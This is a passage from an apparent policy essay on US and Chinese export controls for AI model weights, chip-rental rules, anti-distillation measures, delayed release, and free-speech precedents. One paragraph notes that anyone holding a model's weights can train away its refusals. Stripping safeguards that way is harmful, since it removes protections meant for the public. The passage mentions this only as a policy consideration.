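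Washington and Beijing have thus taken opposite approaches. The June order treated a foreigner's access to a closed model as an export, while American rules did not restrict publication. The Chinese draft treats a transfer of weights as an export, even if officials intend to approve nearly every open release, and it does not restrict access. The Chinese approach makes more sense for protecting weights, because a customer who sends questions to a server never holds the file, but it does nothing against distillation.

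The consultation closed on 15 November, but there was still no final catalogue by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the changes as a proposal. One part of the announcement took effect the day it appeared. Exporters of a listed technology must first register the recipient, the use and the expected price with the ministry, even if the transfer has already begun. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with this requirement. The form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned in November that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register.

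Registration has not stopped releases so far. ITHome reports that on 22 October a state-media account said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licences abroad. That was within a week of the announcement, and Beijing clearly wanted companies to notice.

### How Chinese companies changed their releases

Companies began to hold more back before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reporters link these changes to the October draft, which would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code able to attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

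The draft can't explain all of this. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, and had already run security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since it was already restricting what other firms could do with its largest published one. The draft may have given Alibaba a respectable explanation for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

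Removing hacking material from the training data protects better than teaching a model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can train refusals away, but to restore a missing skill they have to supply the missing material and pay for more training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told reporters that the method was imperfect but a good balance of cost and effect. It probably works best against criminals. A military cyber unit has its own library of attacks to train on, and the PLA could ask a Chinese developer for the unfiltered version.

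The cuts also make it harder to judge how far Chinese developers are behind. If Moonshot publishes a weakened model, outside tests of the model's hacking ability will understate what the company can build. A Western government that relied on such tests would overestimate its lead.

### Does Beijing see weights as a strategic asset?

Some evidence suggests that governments can keep capable weights from rivals. ChinaTalk says China's export-control catalogue has in recent years become a list of technologies that other countries depend on China for, such as processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. Adding AI models to the catalogue groups them with these technologies. Chinese analysts told the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), that updating the catalogue prevents core technologies from leaking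 abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of its best models as "strategic assets". CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treated the draft as a sign that China might be turning away from its long-standing support for open weights.

But a government that thought published weights greatly helped enemy armies would hardly promise automatic licences for publishing them. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had described a likely compromise in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They also explain that openness helps Beijing make up for a shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers a common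 model to design for, and exploits the lack of any American law against published weights.

The proposed bans seem to reflect a fear of attacks on China more than a fear of losing a military lead. They cover malicious code, agents built for sensitive government systems, and models trained on core data. In its explanation, the ministry stresses what criminals and other non-state groups might do. It is also easy for China to allow the release of weights while its models are second best. If a Chinese model became the best in the world, the vague top-ten condition would let officials review it before anyone published it. The draft leaves open whether they would then refuse the licence.

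### Five other measures

The main alternatives to a direct control on weights do quite different jobs. The last column applies R Street's test.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it could not stop | Effect on a rival with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Large training runs | Running a published model | Delays its next model, leaves it the present one |
| Action against distillation | Cheap copying of models on sale | Training, theft, downloads | Little, unless distillation was its quickest route |
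| Testing before release | Publication of a model with a dangerous skill | Releases by other countries | None |
| Delayed release | A rival's immediate use of a new model | Its use after the delay | None |
| Antitrust safe harbour in exchange for releases | Dependence on Chinese models | Any rival's download | None; it adds another free model |

Chip controls are the most effective measure because they slow rivals in building substitutes, but until November they had a large gap. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if it will give a Chinese company more than a set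 amount of computing power. BIS also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS gets a chip's score by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit works out at 750 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, that is enough to run about 4,700 copies of Kimi K3. Training uses more precise operations, of which an H200 manages about 10¹⁵ a second. If the chips kept up 35 per cent of that speed, repeating the training of Kimi K2.5 would take

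5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 22 million seconds,

or more than eight months. A company could rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but that would help it serve customers more than it would help with training, where the chips have to work closely together. The rule counts data centres that share work as one. It therefore binds a rival that wants to train its own frontier model but hardly affects an army that wants to use a published one.

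The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for the power to control remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, and issued the rule although Congress had not passed the act.

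Acting against distillation requires knowing who the customers are. Anthropic could not tell in June which of its users were foreign, and a developer in that position will also struggle to spot a Chinese laboratory using a few thousand ordinary accounts. Identity checks would help, but they would drive away some customers and reduce privacy. Sanctions on a laboratory caught distilling would come after it already had its model.

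Safety researchers most often propose testing models before release. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release each model. To protect a military advantage, the assessment would have to compare the model with the best one that rivals can already download. A test that measures only whether a model is dangerous would block releases that give rivals nothing new, because the Chinese equivalent is just as dangerous and already public. American tests also wouldn't cover the model that Anthropic fears most, one that China trains in secret for its army.

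A delay is cheaper than a refusal. The developer gives defenders early access, waits, and then publishes. With Commey's formula, the rival's expected gain from a release after a delay of d years is

(1 ÷ L) × exp(−L × d)

where L is again the yearly rate at which substitutes arrive. If the average wait for a substitute is four months, a delay of six months cuts the gain from four months of use to about 27 days. If the average wait is 12.6 months, Commey's baseline, the same delay still leaves the rival almost eight months.

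A fixed delay is therefore the wrong rule, since it's too long for some models and too short for others. A better rule would let a company publish its weights once a comparable model is available for download, which some American companies already wait for, for commercial reasons. This would satisfy most of the military users described in the previous section, who need a good model more than the newest one. It would fail if nobody else ever published a comparable model, because the wait would never end.

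An antitrust safe harbour would instead encourage laboratories to release weights. Competitors who pool money and researchers to train a model risk a lawsuit for colluding. The government could promise to tolerate the cooperation if they published the resulting weights. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 is a partial precedent. It lets companies register joint research projects and limits their liability in an antitrust suit to actual damages, instead of triple damages. The safe harbour would aim to give allies and small contractors an American alternative to the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi. It would do no military harm as long as the shared model was no better than the Chinese ones. But if the leading laboratories together produced the best model in the world, they would have to publish the very weights that, under the argument for restricting release, they should keep. Any such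 deal would need to cap the published model's capability, and officials would have to watch that the partners didn't also agree on prices.

### Source code and free speech

An American law against publishing weights would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime.

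Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, 2–1, in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so requiring official permission to publish it was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. In January 2000, before the judges reached a decision, the government relaxed its rules. Programmers could then post encryption source code if they notified the government of the web address, an arrangement quite like the one Beijing now proposes for weights.

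A second appeals court decided *Junger v. Daley* a few months later. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. They added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

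Opponents of a ban on weights can say that a file of numbers is information, and that researchers publish it so that others can study it. The government could fairly reply that people write and read source code, but nobody writes weights by hand or can read them. Weights resemble compiled software, which only a machine can use, and the Bernstein majority carefully limited its ruling to source code. I expect a court would give weights some protection, but less than source code, though neither case involved anything much like weights.

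A court would probably also want to know whether a ban achieved anything. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The encryption controls had the same weakness, because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Frontier models are harder to replace, because a programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, while producing a frontier model takes a great many chips. A ban would do much good only for a model with no foreign equivalent, and it would also be easiest to defend in that case.

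### Washington in December 2026

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires an American developer to get permission before publishing weights. BIS has deleted the only control it ever wrote for weights, which exempted publication. The Commerce Department could try sending a company that is about to publish a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but nobody has tested whether its powers cover publication. It would also have to act before the weights were online, and a company that expected such a letter could publish without warning.

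The White House is concentrating on chips, and even there the government is divided. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it, unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January.
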